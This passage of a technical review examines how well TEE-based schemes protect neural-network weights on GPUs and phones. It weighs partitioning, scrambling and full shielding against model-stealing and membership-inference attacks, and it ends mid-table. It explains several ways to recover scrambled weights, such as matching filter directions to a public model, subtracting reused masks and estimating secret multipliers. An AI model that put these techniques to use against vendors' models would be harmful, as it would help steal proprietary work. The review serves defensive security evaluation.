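The cost is the share of the network's multiplications and additions that take place in the enclave. A convolution needs

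2 × c_in × k² × h × w × c_out

operations, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels, k is the width of the filter, and h and w are the height and width of the output. A fully connected layer, such as the last layer of a classifier, needs 2 × c_in × c_out.

Take a small convolution that reads a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. It has three input channels and 16 filters of 3 by 3, and its output is the same size as the picture. It needs

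2 × 3 × 9 × 32 × 32 × 16 = 884,736 operations,

but it has only 432 weights, because it reuses each filter at all 1,024 positions. The last layer of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 has more than 51,000 weights and needs only 2 × 512 × 100 = 102,400 operations. So the convolution does more than eight times the work with less than 1% of the weights. A design that hides a small share of the weights can therefore still give the enclave a lot to do.

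Li and colleagues checked that the operation count was a reasonable stand-in for time. On an SGX system, three of the designs became steadily slower as the enclave's share of the operations rose. They also cite earlier work that found enclaves to be about 30 times slower than GPUs. If that is right, and crossings between the two take no time, a network with a share p of its operations in the enclave takes about

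(1 − p) + 30p = 1 + 29p

times as long as it would on the GPU alone. A share of 10% makes it 3.9 times slower, and a share of 80% makes it 24 times slower.

### How much the enclave had to hold

Li and colleagues repeated the attacks on all 20 victims at a range of settings. For deep and shallow layers, they moved the boundary one convolution or residual block at a time. For Magnitude and SOTER, they tried eight values, the three highest being 70%, 90% and 100%. The table gives the average share of operations that had to run in the enclave, and its third column gives the number of victims for which no smaller setting was safe.

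| Part shielded | Share needed to stop stealing | Victims (of 20) that needed full shielding | Share needed to stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82.73% | 12 | 20.97% |
| Shallow layers | 93.50% | 17 | 71.30% |
| Large-magnitude weights | 82.18% | 9 | 53.21% |
| Intermediate layers | 97.02% | 17 | 45.98% |

In 55 of the 80 combinations, stopping the theft required shielding the whole model. Shielding only the lower average shares would still save little time. By the rough formula above, shielding a share of 82% makes the network about 25 times slower than on a GPU, compared with 30 times for full shielding. Li and colleagues' alternative, which trains small private slices to put in the enclave, needed an average share of 3.44%.

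Two very low values for ResNet34, 5.22% on UTKFace and 20.35% on CIFAR-10, make Magnitude's average look better than it should. These are two of the cases in which the attack on Magnitude's default setting had failed, probably because the surrogate didn't train properly. Without these two values, the average is 90%.

Li and colleagues don't give a number for the tolerance, but the same two cases suggest a range. With ResNet34, Magnitude's default setting apparently counted as safe on UTKFace, where the attack scored 0.3 percentage points below the black-box baseline, and as unsafe on CIFAR-10, where the attack scored 2.2 points above it. If they used one tolerance throughout, it was between those values.

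That is a strict test for measurements in which a difference of a point or two means little, so some of the 100% results may come from noise. For example, for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a deep-layer partition apparently failed even when it exposed only the first convolution. A thief would probably gain little from that layer, because the public model already has one that detects much the same edges and colours. The averages are better read as the amount of shielding needed to pass this test than as the exact share of a network that holds secrets. But noise of this size can't explain the failure of the recommended settings, since most of those attacks were tens of points above the baseline.

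The share of the work that the enclave had to do also varied widely between datasets. Protecting AlexNet by hiding its deep layers required 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39.44% on STL10 and UTKFace. For ResNet18, the share was 37.46% on UTKFace and 100% on the other three datasets. The share could also differ between two sizes of the same design. For example, hiding the shallow layers on CIFAR-10 required 100% for ResNet18 and 75.50% for ResNet34.

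Li and colleagues describe the locations of the smallest safe settings as random, which is a slight overstatement. When deep layers were shielded, the average was 52% on UTKFace and 93% on the other datasets. UTKFace has only four classes, and the black-box attacker already reaches more than 45% accuracy on it, so exposed weights have less to add. Still, a vendor could not have predicted from STL10 that AlexNet needed 39% and ResNet18 needed 100%. The vendor would have to train a new surrogate for each setting, and repeat this for the next model.

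Membership inference took less shielded computation to stop, especially when the shielded layers were deep. For AlexNet, shielding the deep layers that do 15.78% of the computation was enough on all four datasets. This fits Mo and colleagues' earlier finding that the last layers reveal the most about the training data, and those layers need relatively few operations.

These lower figures are less reliable than the stealing results because they depend on the confidence-score classifier that made SOTER look safer than it was. With that classifier, hiding random layers that held 0.10% of the operations counted as safe for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. But simply checking whether the surrogate's answer was correct would have worked well against the same victim at SOTER's recommended setting.

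### TensorShield: choosing what the public model lacks

The four designs in this search hide parts of the model based on position, size or chance. None of these criteria depends on what the attacker already has. Even a layer that is essential to the network is not worth hiding if the public model has one that does the same job.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, made this the basis of their selection. TensorShield works with tensors, which are blocks of weights such as all the filters of one convolution. It gives each tensor k a score:

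I_k = [ (1/n) × Σ (∂L/∂w_i) × Δw_i ] × [ 1 − cos(A_victim, A_public) ]

The first bracket estimates how much the tensor contributed to training. For each of its n weights, it multiplies the gradient of the loss L by the latest change in the weight, Δw_i, which gives roughly the change in the loss that this weight caused. Dividing by n prevents a tensor from scoring highly just because it is large. (As printed, the sum is negative when the loss falls, so the score presumably uses its size.)

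The second bracket measures how far the victim has moved from the public model. The two subscripted A terms are heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of a picture influence a network's decision. If a tensor gives similar maps in both models, the cosine is close to 1 and the bracket is close to 0.

Suppose one tensor has a training contribution of 0.8 and its heat maps have a cosine of 0.95. Its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.04. A second tensor has a contribution of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.5, so its score is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. TensorShield would hide the second tensor first, even though it contributed a quarter as much to training, because a thief could get a good substitute for the first from the public model.

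The score only ranks the tensors. To decide how many to hide, Sun, Jiang and colleagues simulate the theft. They hide the k highest-scoring tensors and attack the partition as the benchmark did, with public weights and a few labelled pictures. They accept a selection once the simulated thief's accuracy is no more than one point above its accuracy under full shielding. They then hide a smaller percentage of each selected tensor, as long as the accuracy stays within that limit.

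A full simulation usually takes 100 passes over the labelled pictures. Sun, Jiang and colleagues shorten it by watching the surrogate's loss at the start of training. If the exposed weights are useful, the loss starts lower than under full shielding, or its early decline looks different. In their example, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, hiding nine or ten tensors gave almost the same loss curve as hiding everything, while hiding seven did not. With this shortcut, a simulation took 10.9 passes on average.

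TensorShield deals with membership inference separately. It compares the gradients and activations from training pictures with those from new pictures. Where the two differ noticeably, it masks the intermediate results before they leave the enclave.

### What TensorShield achieved

Sun, Jiang and colleagues tested four networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used the same attack software as the benchmark and a similar query limit. Compared with attacks on a fully shielded model, stealing against TensorShield was on average 1.03 times as accurate and membership inference 1.00 times. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield hid only about 8% of the weights.

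On a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone processor, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times faster than Occlumency, which runs the whole network in the enclave. The speedup was greater for larger pictures. ResNet18 took 0.124 seconds to process a CIFAR-100 picture with TensorShield and 0.299 seconds with Occlumency. For a Tiny-ImageNet picture, which is larger, it took 0.863 seconds with TensorShield and 3.821 seconds with Occlumency.

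Sun, Jiang and colleagues also attacked DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and ShadowNet, and their results agree with the benchmark's. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, they extended DarkneTZ's shielding to the last four layers, which hold more than 85% of the weights, and the thief still did much better than against a fully shielded model. Like Li and colleagues, they found that the best place for the boundary varied between datasets.

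So TensorShield is consistent with the benchmark's measurements but contradicts the broader conclusion that a vendor must hide nearly everything. The benchmark tested a few simple orders for hiding the parts of a network, and a poor order can require hiding almost the whole network even if a small, well-chosen set would be enough. If the important tensors are scattered, a partition that starts from one end has to hide every layer up to the one containing the last important tensor.

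A comparison in the same paper supports this explanation. Sun, Jiang and colleagues also chose tensors with an adapted version of ElasticTrainer, a method for speeding up training. This method does not take the public model into account, but its selection also reached the black-box level. TensorShield needed 70% fewer weights on average, a difference of 17.6 percentage points, which implies roughly 25% of the weights for ElasticTrainer and 7% for TensorShield. Selecting tensors by two different scores therefore produced fairly small sets that passed the test. The 7% is not comparable with the benchmark's 82%, which is a share of operations rather than weights.

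These small sets may be less safe than the evaluation suggests. TensorShield keeps hiding tensors until a particular attack fails, and its evaluation then uses essentially the same attack. A thief could try a different one. With ResNet18, about 92% of the fine-tuned weights remain readable, and a thief could, for example, keep them fixed and train only the missing ones. In the benchmark's ResNet34 results, some surrogates looked no better than black-box even though they came from partitions that yielded working copies in a separate set of experiments. So the exposed weights may still be useful to a thief even when one attack fails to exploit them.

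In TensorShield, "shielded" can mean either that a tensor runs in the enclave or that it is scrambled and left on the GPU. TensorShield scrambles a selected tensor when it would run faster on the GPU. This happened with the larger pictures in STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but not with CIFAR-100, where the selected tensors ran in the enclave. Sun, Jiang and colleagues count scrambled tensors as hidden but describe no attempt to unscramble the ones in their own system, so the result for the larger pictures depends on how hard the scrambling is to undo.

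*TensorShield* makes a strong case that the earlier selection rules were poor, but its evidence that hiding a small part is safe is weaker because it considers only one kind of attacker. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to adapters, hiding only those that matter most for stealing the model. It also reported that the surrogate was no more accurate than under full shielding, at about 39%.

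### Why a fully shielded model is slow

Partitioning only makes sense if hiding the whole model is too slow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the slowdown in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* by running a fully connected network on a Raspberry Pi 3 under OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's Secure World. The enclave itself added little overhead, but loading the network a few layers at a time slowed it greatly. Larger networks would have to be loaded this way because trusted programs on that board have only about 30 MB of memory by default. *Amulet* (2025) also identifies limited trusted memory as the main bottleneck for designs that shield every layer on such devices.

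The other cause is that the protected area cannot use the accelerator. Neither obstacle is inherent in hiding a model. If the protected area could grow on demand and use the accelerator, there would be much less reason to divide the network. Two recent prototypes provide both capabilities on ordinary Arm chips.

### ASGARD: a virtual machine with its own accelerator

*ASGARD*, from the NDSS symposium of February 2025, puts the whole network in a protected virtual machine instead of TrustZone's Secure World. A virtual machine is a self-contained operating system that shares a processor with others, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. In *ASGARD*, a small trusted hypervisor keeps Android from reading the protected machine's memory. The hypervisor gives that machine the NPU when the network runs, then resets the NPU before anything else can use it. It also controls the hardware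 that restricts which memory each device can read, so a malicious device can't copy the weights either.

The virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system, so it can use the chip maker's NPU driver without changes. Earlier attempts to put an accelerator inside TrustZone had to rewrite that driver or change the phone's most privileged firmware.

ASGARD ran on a Rockchip RK3588S, a commercial Arm chip with an NPU, under Android 13. A full request to MobileNetV1, including the time to hand over the NPU, took 2.01% longer than without protection. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the NPU interrupting the main processor each time it reaches an operation it doesn't support. Android handles those interrupts, so the processor has to leave the protected machine and return to it. This switching made the text-generating half of a small transformer 33.88% slower.

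ASGARD reduces interruptions by grouping the unsupported operations together where the order allows. This cut the transformer's overhead to 3.26%. Across six networks for images and text, overhead ranged from −1.36% to 6.07%. The negative figure is for a network that ran slightly faster than its unprotected version, which didn't have the improved order.

In the MobileNetV1 test, *ASGARD* was 4.3 times faster than a simulated version of ShadowNet, which partitions the network. It was still 1.4 times faster when its designers removed ShadowNet's scrambling and left only the crossings between the enclave and the accelerator. ShadowNet hides less than ASGARD and takes longer, so the usual argument for dividing the network no longer holds on a device that can run both. The ShadowNet figures come from a reconstruction by ASGARD's designers, but they left some of the communication time out of the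 measurements, which favoured ShadowNet.

### TZ-LLM: whole language models in TrustZone

ASGARD's test networks were small enough to fit in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory. Language models are much larger. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four of them in TrustZone for *TZ-LLM*, a paper for the EuroSys 2026 conference. The largest, Llama-3-8B, has 8 billion weights and takes up 7.9 GB when stored with 8 bits per weight.

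A phone can't permanently set aside that much memory for an enclave, since even expensive phones have at most 24 GB. But preparing the memory each time causes a long wait. TrustZone can protect only a few continuous stretches of memory, so the system must move other programs' data out of the way and then load and decrypt the weights. For Llama-3-8B, a simple version of this added up to 11.6 seconds. Reading a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) then took 164 seconds on the main processor.

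A transformer uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM's enclave starts computing with the first layers while it makes room for the later ones and decrypts them. To share the NPU, TZ-LLM leaves most of the driver in the untrusted operating system and puts only the code that starts protected jobs in the enclave. That code is about 1,000 lines long, compared with an estimated 60,000 for the whole driver and the parts of Linux it relies on. The enclave checks every job before running it, because an attacker may control the rest of the driver.

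Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with 16 GB of memory and an NPU. They measured how long the first token of an answer took to appear and how fast the rest followed. The overhead depends on which unprotected system theirs is compared with.

| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple TrustZone version, without the NPU | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
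| Unprotected model loaded from storage for each request | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model already in memory, longer prompts | 8.1% to 21.2% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

These are averages over realistic tasks, such as summarising a chat or operating an app. Short conversational prompts require little computing while the weights load, and the overhead compared with a model already in memory was 2.5 to 3.7 times. Keeping some of the weights in protected memory between requests reduces the wait but leaves less memory for other apps.

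Neither prototype's designers ran a model-stealing experiment. They argue that the attacker can't read any weights and so can do no better than the black-box baseline. This argument holds only if the isolation has no flaws, whereas the benchmark's evidence depends on whether a surrogate happened to train well.

The threat models for both designs also exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, and neither does the virtual machine that ASGARD uses on current chips, so someone with the right equipment could try to read the weights directly from the memory chips. This risk is no reason to prefer a partition, because the benchmark excluded physical attacks too, but it matters when the attacker owns the device.

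### What customers' devices can run

Some GPUs can protect a whole model without any of this engineering. The main example is Nvidia's Hopper chips, which have a confidential computing mode. Consumer cards lacked this mode when Li and colleagues compared the two in 2024, and Sun, Jiang and colleagues described such chips in 2025 as designed for cloud servers. A customer who runs a vendor's model in a data centre may be able to use one, but that doesn't help a vendor whose customers have gaming PCs or phones. Neither group reports a measured slowdown for the confidential mode.

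Most of the phone hardware that ASGARD and TZ-LLM need already exists, but the software doesn't. Android 13 includes the protected virtual machines that ASGARD builds on, but they protect only work on the main processor. *ASGARD* examined what it would take to extend this protection to the accelerator on Google's Pixel 6 and concluded that it was feasible, but didn't implement it. TZ-LLM runs on OpenHarmony, an open-source relative of Huawei's phone system, and needs small changes to both Linux and the enclave's operating system. In March 2026, *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another system from the same institute, also addressed protecting language models on phones.

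Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture would give protected virtual machines encrypted memory, but the ASGARD paper reports finding no chip that offered it at the time of writing. Wang, Shi and colleagues also say that phones lack hardware for confidential virtual machines.

A company that only sells an app can't install either prototype by itself, because both change software that the phone maker controls. But the company can choose which of its model's weights to expose, and it can scramble them before they leave the enclave.

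## Does scrambling the exposed weights of image networks stop the attack?

Simple scrambling doesn't stop the attack. SOTER and ShadowNet both scramble the layers they expose, and the benchmark's attack still closed most of the gap to no-shield accuracy against each. An attacker who has the public model can work out the scrambling and reverse it. Against three later schemes (GroupCover, Phantom and ConvShatter), the reported surrogates were about as accurate as black-box ones, or less accurate. Most of those results come from the designers' own tests, and Phantom's tests left out an attacker who compares the exposed weights with a public model.

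### How the enclave undoes the scrambling

Scrambling works because a simple change to a linear layer's weights makes an equally simple change to its output, which the enclave can correct.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). Each row does the job of one filter. For the input x = (4, 5), the correct output is

Wx = (1×4 + 2×5, 3×4 − 1×5) = (14, 7).

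The vendor multiplies the first row by 2 and the second by 10, then swaps them. The GPU sees only the rows (30, −10) and (2, 4), and computes

W′x = (30×4 − 10×5, 2×4 + 4×5) = (70, 28).

The enclave stores the multipliers and the order. It divides 70 by 10 and 28 by 2, swaps the results and gets (14, 7). In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the GPU would do 262,144 multiplications and the enclave only 512 divisions.

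The scrambled rows alone don't reveal the originals, but suppose the attacker knows that the vendor fine-tuned this layer from a public one with the rows (1.1, 1.9) and (2.8, −1.2). The attacker can compare rows by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't change the similarity either. The scrambled row (30, −10) has a similarity of 0.997 to the second public row and 0.20 to the first, so it must correspond to the second. It is also about 10.4 times as long as that public row, and dividing it by 10.4 gives roughly (2.9, −1.0), close to the true (3, −1).

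Real filters are easier to match than these rows because they often contain hundreds of numbers, and two unrelated lists that long almost never point in similar directions by chance.

### SOTER: one secret number per layer

SOTER does less than the scrambling in this example. It leaves the weights of an exposed layer in order, so the attacker has only the layer's secret multiplier to find. Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO*, estimate it from the variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. Multiplying every weight by μ multiplies the variance by μ², so

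μ ≈ √(variance of the exposed weights / variance of the public weights).

If the exposed layer has a variance of 0.09 and the public one 0.01, the secret number is about 3. The estimate is good as long as fine-tuning hasn't changed the variance of the weights much.

Shen and colleagues considered how the secret numbers might leak, but only through the data that crosses between the enclave and the GPU. If an exposed layer feeds a ReLU in the enclave, the attacker sees μ₁z go in and ReLU(z) come out, and can divide one by the other to get μ₁ wherever z is positive. SOTER therefore multiplies the ReLU's output by a second secret number, μ₂, so that the attacker learns only the ratio of the two. The enclave also replaces each layer's number from time to time, but this doesn't help against an attacker with the public model, who just gets another multiple of the same weights.

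### ShadowNet: masks that cancel out

ShadowNet also hides the direction of each filter. Sun and colleagues replace a filter w_i with

ŵ_i = λ_i w_i + f_i

where λ_i is a secret multiplier and f_i is a mask, meaning a filter of large random numbers. The enclave subtracts the mask's output from the GPU's result and divides by λ_i.

To do this, the enclave needs the mask's output, which takes as much work to compute as the original filter's. ShadowNet has the GPU do that work too, so it shuffles the masks in with the scrambled filters in the same layer and exposes them all. A separate mask for every filter would double the GPU's work, so Sun and colleagues set an expansion ratio of 1.2 and reuse the masks. A layer with 64 filters becomes one with 76, and each of the 12 added masks is used for about five filters.

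Exposing the masks and reusing them both help the attacker. Ignoring the multiplier, if an original filter is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and its mask is (5, −8, 3), the GPU holds their sum, (5.2, −8.1, 3.3). It also holds the mask elsewhere in the layer, and subtracting the mask from the sum gives back the original filter. If two filters share a mask, subtracting one masked filter from the other gives the difference between the originals, which also consists of small numbers. If their masks differ, the masks don't cancel and the result contains large numbers.

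Zhang and colleagues subtracted the exposed filters in a layer from one another, pair by pair, and kept the differences with a variance below 0.01. This test works because trained weights are tiny compared with the masks. In the first layer of ResNet18, masking had raised the variance at least a hundredfold. The test is also quick, since 76 filters form only 2,850 pairs.

So far the attacker hasn't needed a public model. The attacker now has the filters but not their order, which matters because the next layer expects each output in a particular place. Zhang and colleagues restored the order by matching each filter with the nearest public one, which worked for more than 95% of them. (In the main text of the benchmark, and again in the extension by Li and colleagues, the 95% appears as a share of the weights, but the appendix that explains the attack gives it as a share of filter positions.)

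A higher expansion ratio wouldn't have stopped this attack. Even with a separate mask for each of the 64 filters, every mask would still be in the exposed layer, and the attacker would have 8,128 pairs to try instead of 2,850. This differs from Sun and colleagues' analysis, in which more masks improve security by enlarging the feasible set.

This demonstration has a gap because Zhang and colleagues' account of ShadowNet leaves out the multipliers λ_i, which are in the 2020 preprint. With them, subtracting the mask leaves λ_i w_i, which may be much longer than any public filter or point the opposite way. The attacker would need a different variance threshold and would have to match filters by direction instead of distance, then estimate the multiplier as in the two-row example. These are small changes, so the multipliers probably would not prevent the attack.

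### GroupCover: a general fault and a replacement

The same kind of attack works on other schemes. In *GroupCover* (ICML 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a common fault in existing scrambling schemes, which they call the "fragility of randomness". They report that it lets an attacker recover about 97% of the secret model. One of them, Ziqi Zhang, also led the benchmark.

Their main finding, as Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) later described it in *MirageNet*, is that fine-tuned weights keep a high cosine similarity to the public weights they started from. This lets an attacker match the two and reverse simple linear transformations such as SOTER's.

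Researchers also found a way to attack schemes that alter only a few weights, such as NNSplitter, which changes about 0.002% of them. When sorted by size, the weights of a trained layer normally form a smooth curve, but the altered ones stand out as clusters. An attacker can then retrain only the altered weights and keep the rest.

GroupCover uses more randomness than earlier schemes and makes the weights obscure one another, which its designers call mutual covering. If an exposed filter combines several originals, it no longer points in the same direction as any single public filter, so simple matching fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report security comparable to the black-box baseline and more than three times better than existing schemes, with 19% overhead compared with an unprotected model and negligible loss of accuracy.

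### Phantom: real layers among decoys

*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025), a USENIX Security paper, leaves the victim's weights unchanged and adds decoys, small extra convolutions trained to make the network's answers as wrong as possible. The GPU runs both the real layers and the decoys. The enclave holds a key that records which outputs are real, and it passes on only those.

A search program chooses the decoys, and the search took 18 to 38 hours for each model. Bai and colleagues tested one version with decoys throughout the network and another with decoys after only three layers. They chose those three layers by trying a decoy after each layer in turn and keeping the positions that most hampered a thief.

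Bai and colleagues made nine victims by fine-tuning public AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Without the key, the exposed network did no better than guessing. They then let an attacker train it on 10% of the victim's training data, far more than in the benchmark. The table gives averages over the nine victims for the three-layer version and two other starting points. The ranges come from using two training speeds.

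| Attacker's starting point | Accuracy after training on 10% of the data |
|---|---|
| Exposed network, decoys included | 8.5% to 9.2% |
| Random weights | 51.3% |
| Public model | 74.4% to 79.3% |

Bai and colleagues count the defence as successful because the first figure is below the second. But no sensible attacker would settle for 9% when they could ignore the exposed network, download a public model and reach almost 80%. The result shows that the decoys make the exposed network a terrible starting point if the attacker leaves them in, but the weights around them could still be useful.

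The second attack made 30,000 queries and trained a surrogate on the answers. The surrogate's average accuracy was 6.99%, no better than guessing on these datasets. A surrogate that starts from a public model and learns from 30,000 correct labels should do far better, even if the whole victim is in the enclave. Most likely, the queries went to the network without its key, so the labels were wrong. A thief who has copied the files would get those wrong labels, but a customer who owns the device gets correct ones.

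Neither attack includes a search for the decoys. The real layers are still close to the public model's, while a decoy has no counterpart there and may even have filters of a different size. An attacker could compare the layers with the public model's, delete those without a match and be left with the victim's own weights. Bai and colleagues say in one passage that the enclave masks the weights before sending them to the GPU, which would prevent a direct comparison, but their own fine-tuning attack assumes that the attacker can read the weights.

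Phantom's timings also weaken the case for it. Bai and colleagues ran a version of ResNet-18 that replaces each convolution with two branches, using batches of 100 pictures.

| Where the network runs | Newer SGX server | Older SGX desktop |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only, no protection | 2.51 ms | 4.65 ms |
| Phantom, decoys after three layers | 11.33 ms | 196.12 ms |
| Phantom, decoys throughout | 37.11 ms | 543.05 ms |
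| Enclave only | 34.27 ms | 492.70 ms |

With decoys throughout the network, Phantom was slower on both machines than running the whole network inside the enclave. On the newer server, the three-layer version was about three times faster than the enclave alone, but 4.5 times slower than the unprotected GPU. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU took more than half of that version's running time. The newer server's SGX can protect up to 512 GB of memory, so computing inside the enclave is no longer the main bottleneck.

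### ConvShatter: a shared mask again

Zheng and colleagues posted *MirageNet* in January 2026 and call their scheme ConvShatter. It splits each filter W_i into a leftover part B_i and a combination of random filters that the whole layer shares:

W_i = B_i + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c_K P_K

The GPU receives the leftovers, the shared filters P and some decoys. The vendor shuffles the filters and the input channels within them. The enclave keeps the coefficients c and the true order, and uses them to reassemble the outputs. A layer usually needs only 4 to 16 shared filters, so the extra work for the GPU is modest.

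Zheng and colleagues tested a wider range of attackers than Bai and colleagues did. Zheng's attackers match filters by cosine similarity, look for decoys with statistical tests, fine-tune the exposed network and query the victim, with up to 10% of the training data. The table shows the average relative accuracies that Zheng and colleagues report. The recovered shares are approximations calculated here from those averages.

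| Protection | Relative accuracy | Recovered share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 100% |
| Magnitude | 2.44 | 90% |
| SOTER | 2.25 | 78% |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 | 59% |
| GroupCover | 1.14 | 9% |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 | −28% |

The figure for ConvShatter can't measure protection. An attacker can always ignore the exposed weights and carry out a black-box attack, so a relative accuracy well below 1.00 means that the attacker used those weights badly. The ShadowNet figure is also suspicious, because the benchmark's attack typically recovered nearly all of the gap against ShadowNet. Zheng and colleagues' attackers probably undid less of the scrambling, which makes their results for GroupCover and ConvShatter less reassuring too.

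The formulas suggest a stronger attack. Zheng and colleagues describe one version of ConvShatter in which each filter has its own coefficients, but to save time they give all the filters in a layer the same ones, and both of their printed algorithms work this way. The same combination, S = c₁P₁ + … + c_K P_K, is then missing from every filter, and

B_i − B_j = (W_i − S) − (W_j − S) = W_i − W_j.

Like ShadowNet, this scheme reuses a mask, but here one mask covers the whole layer. The attacker could use the small differences to tell which exposed filters are leftovers and which are random. The attacker could then estimate the mask S, because the average of the leftovers is the average original filter minus S, and the public model provides a good guess at the average original filter. Shuffling the filters doesn't change their average, although the attacker would still have to undo the shuffling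 of the channels.

Nobody seems to have tried this attack, and none of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues list subtracts one filter from another. The case for it is therefore based on the formulas, and an experiment might reveal obstacles.

AlexNet processed about 71% as many pictures per second with ConvShatter as with a plain combination of enclave and GPU. With GroupCover, it processed 56% as many, so each picture took about 78% longer. GroupCover's designers report a much lower overhead of 19%, though the two groups used different baselines. Zheng and colleagues' figures also need some caution because their paper looks unfinished. The abstract gives the saving in overhead as 16%, followed by a reminder to "replace with the concrete value or percentage".

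### Why cheap scrambling is easy to match

The enclave can undo these transformations with little computation because they involve few secret numbers, but that also makes the secrets easy to recover. A typical convolution with 64 input channels and 64 filters of 3 by 3 has 36,864 weights. SOTER hides them with one number, and ConvShatter uses a handful of coefficients and two shuffled orders. An attacker who knows roughly what the weights should be has far more information than they need to work out the secrets.

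Mixing the filters, as GroupCover does, increases the number of secrets, but mixing alone wouldn't stop the attack. Suppose each exposed filter were a secret combination of all 64 originals. Each would have 576 weights but only 64 unknown coefficients. The attacker could find the coefficients that best reproduce those weights from the public filters, then reverse the combination. GroupCover also uses masking, so this attack doesn't directly apply to it.

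Masking every weight with a separate random number would leave the attacker nothing to match, if those numbers stayed secret inside the enclave. But the enclave would then have to compute the masks' output, which takes as much arithmetic as the original layer. Xiong and colleagues say this can make inference a hundred times slower.

If a vendor trains a network from scratch, the attacker has no public model to match it against, though ShadowNet's masks would still cancel. Researchers keep breaking the schemes that protect fine-tuned networks, including language models. *Game of Arrows* used the directions of weights to break the existing lightweight schemes for language models and proposed a replacement, which *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke.

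SOTER and ShadowNet both failed against attacks designed to undo their scrambling. GroupCover did well in its designers' tests and slightly less well in those of Zheng and colleagues, who were proposing a rival scheme and used a general similarity attack instead of one built for GroupCover. The only evidence so far for Phantom and ConvShatter comes from their designers. ConvShatter has been tested against an attacker who matches filters with a public model, but Phantom, which leaves the real weights unchanged, has not.

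## Does scrambling protect partitioned language models?

Scrambling hasn't protected partitioned language models for long. An attacker can undo the earlier schemes by comparing the scrambled weights with a public model. ArrowCloak and LoRO, two replacements published in 2025, looked almost as safe as full shielding in their designers' tests. In August and September 2026, new attacks broke both and rebuilt the models with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the unbroken schemes have not yet been tested against an attack designed for them.

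### What a transformer sends to the GPU

A transformer's computation has three parts. Its linear layers multiply data by weights. Its attention layers also multiply pieces of data by one another. The remaining steps include activation functions and normalisation (which keeps the numbers in a stable range). *Game of Arrows*, a USENIX Security paper from 2025, puts their shares of the computation at about 66%, 25% and less than 8%, respectively.

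Most designs keep the third kind in the enclave and leave the other two to the GPU. The vendor scrambles the linear layers because they hold nearly all the weights. The enclave also masks the data it sends out. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on systems that prepare those masks in advance, but masking data is a separate problem from hiding the weights.

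Scrambling suits large models because the GPU's work grows faster than the enclave's. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the GPU does about n times as much arithmetic as the enclave needs to undo a simple scrambling. The ratio is about 768 in the smaller models below and about 4,096 in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

*SecureInfer* (2025), tested on LLaMA-2, shields more than the usual minimum. Its SGX enclave runs the non-linear steps, the attention-head projections, the feed-forward transformations and any LoRA adapters, and the GPU receives the other matrix multiplications in encrypted form. Wang et al. also keep the adapters in the enclave, but they hide only what the vendor trained on private data.

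### ArrowMatch: scrambled weights still point the same way

The simplest schemes for transformers work like SOTER's. They treat a layer as a list of weight vectors, one for each output number, and multiply the vectors by secret numbers, shuffle their order, or do both. As with image networks, neither operation changes a vector's direction.

Suppose that a public model contains the vector (2, 1, 2). Fine-tuning changes it to (2.1, 0.9, 2), and the vendor multiplies it by a secret 5, which gives (10.5, 4.5, 10). The cosine of the angle between the public vector and the scrambled one is

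(2×10.5 + 1×4.5 + 2×10) / (3 × 15.18) = 45.5 / 45.54, or 0.999,

where 3 and 15.18 are the lengths of the two vectors. A different public vector, (1, −2, 2), has a cosine of only 0.47 with the scrambled one. The match identifies the original, and comparing the two lengths gives the multiplier.

Real weight vectors are much easier to tell apart. *Game of Arrows* measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between fine-tuned vectors and public ones, across three models and four datasets. On average, a fine-tuned vector was 0.0006 from the public vector it came from and 0.80 from the next closest one. Fine-tuning changes directions so little because the vendor wants to keep the public model's general abilities.

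The ArrowMatch attack in *Game of Arrows* uses these directions to put the vectors back in order, then corrects their lengths by training on a few labelled examples. Much as in the 2023 benchmark, the attacker knows which public model the victim came from and has less than 1% as many labelled examples as the victim was trained on.

There were 12 victim models. Eight came from training BERT-Base and GPT2-Base separately on each of four text tasks from GLUE, a standard collection. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). The ninth was a larger model, GPT2-XL, trained only on SST-2. The other three were copies of ViT-Base, an image transformer, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the Food101 photographs.

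The table gives the average relative accuracy of two attacks on five scrambling schemes. The naive attack trains the scrambled weights as they are, without using the public model.

| Scheme | How it scrambles the weights | Naive attack | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
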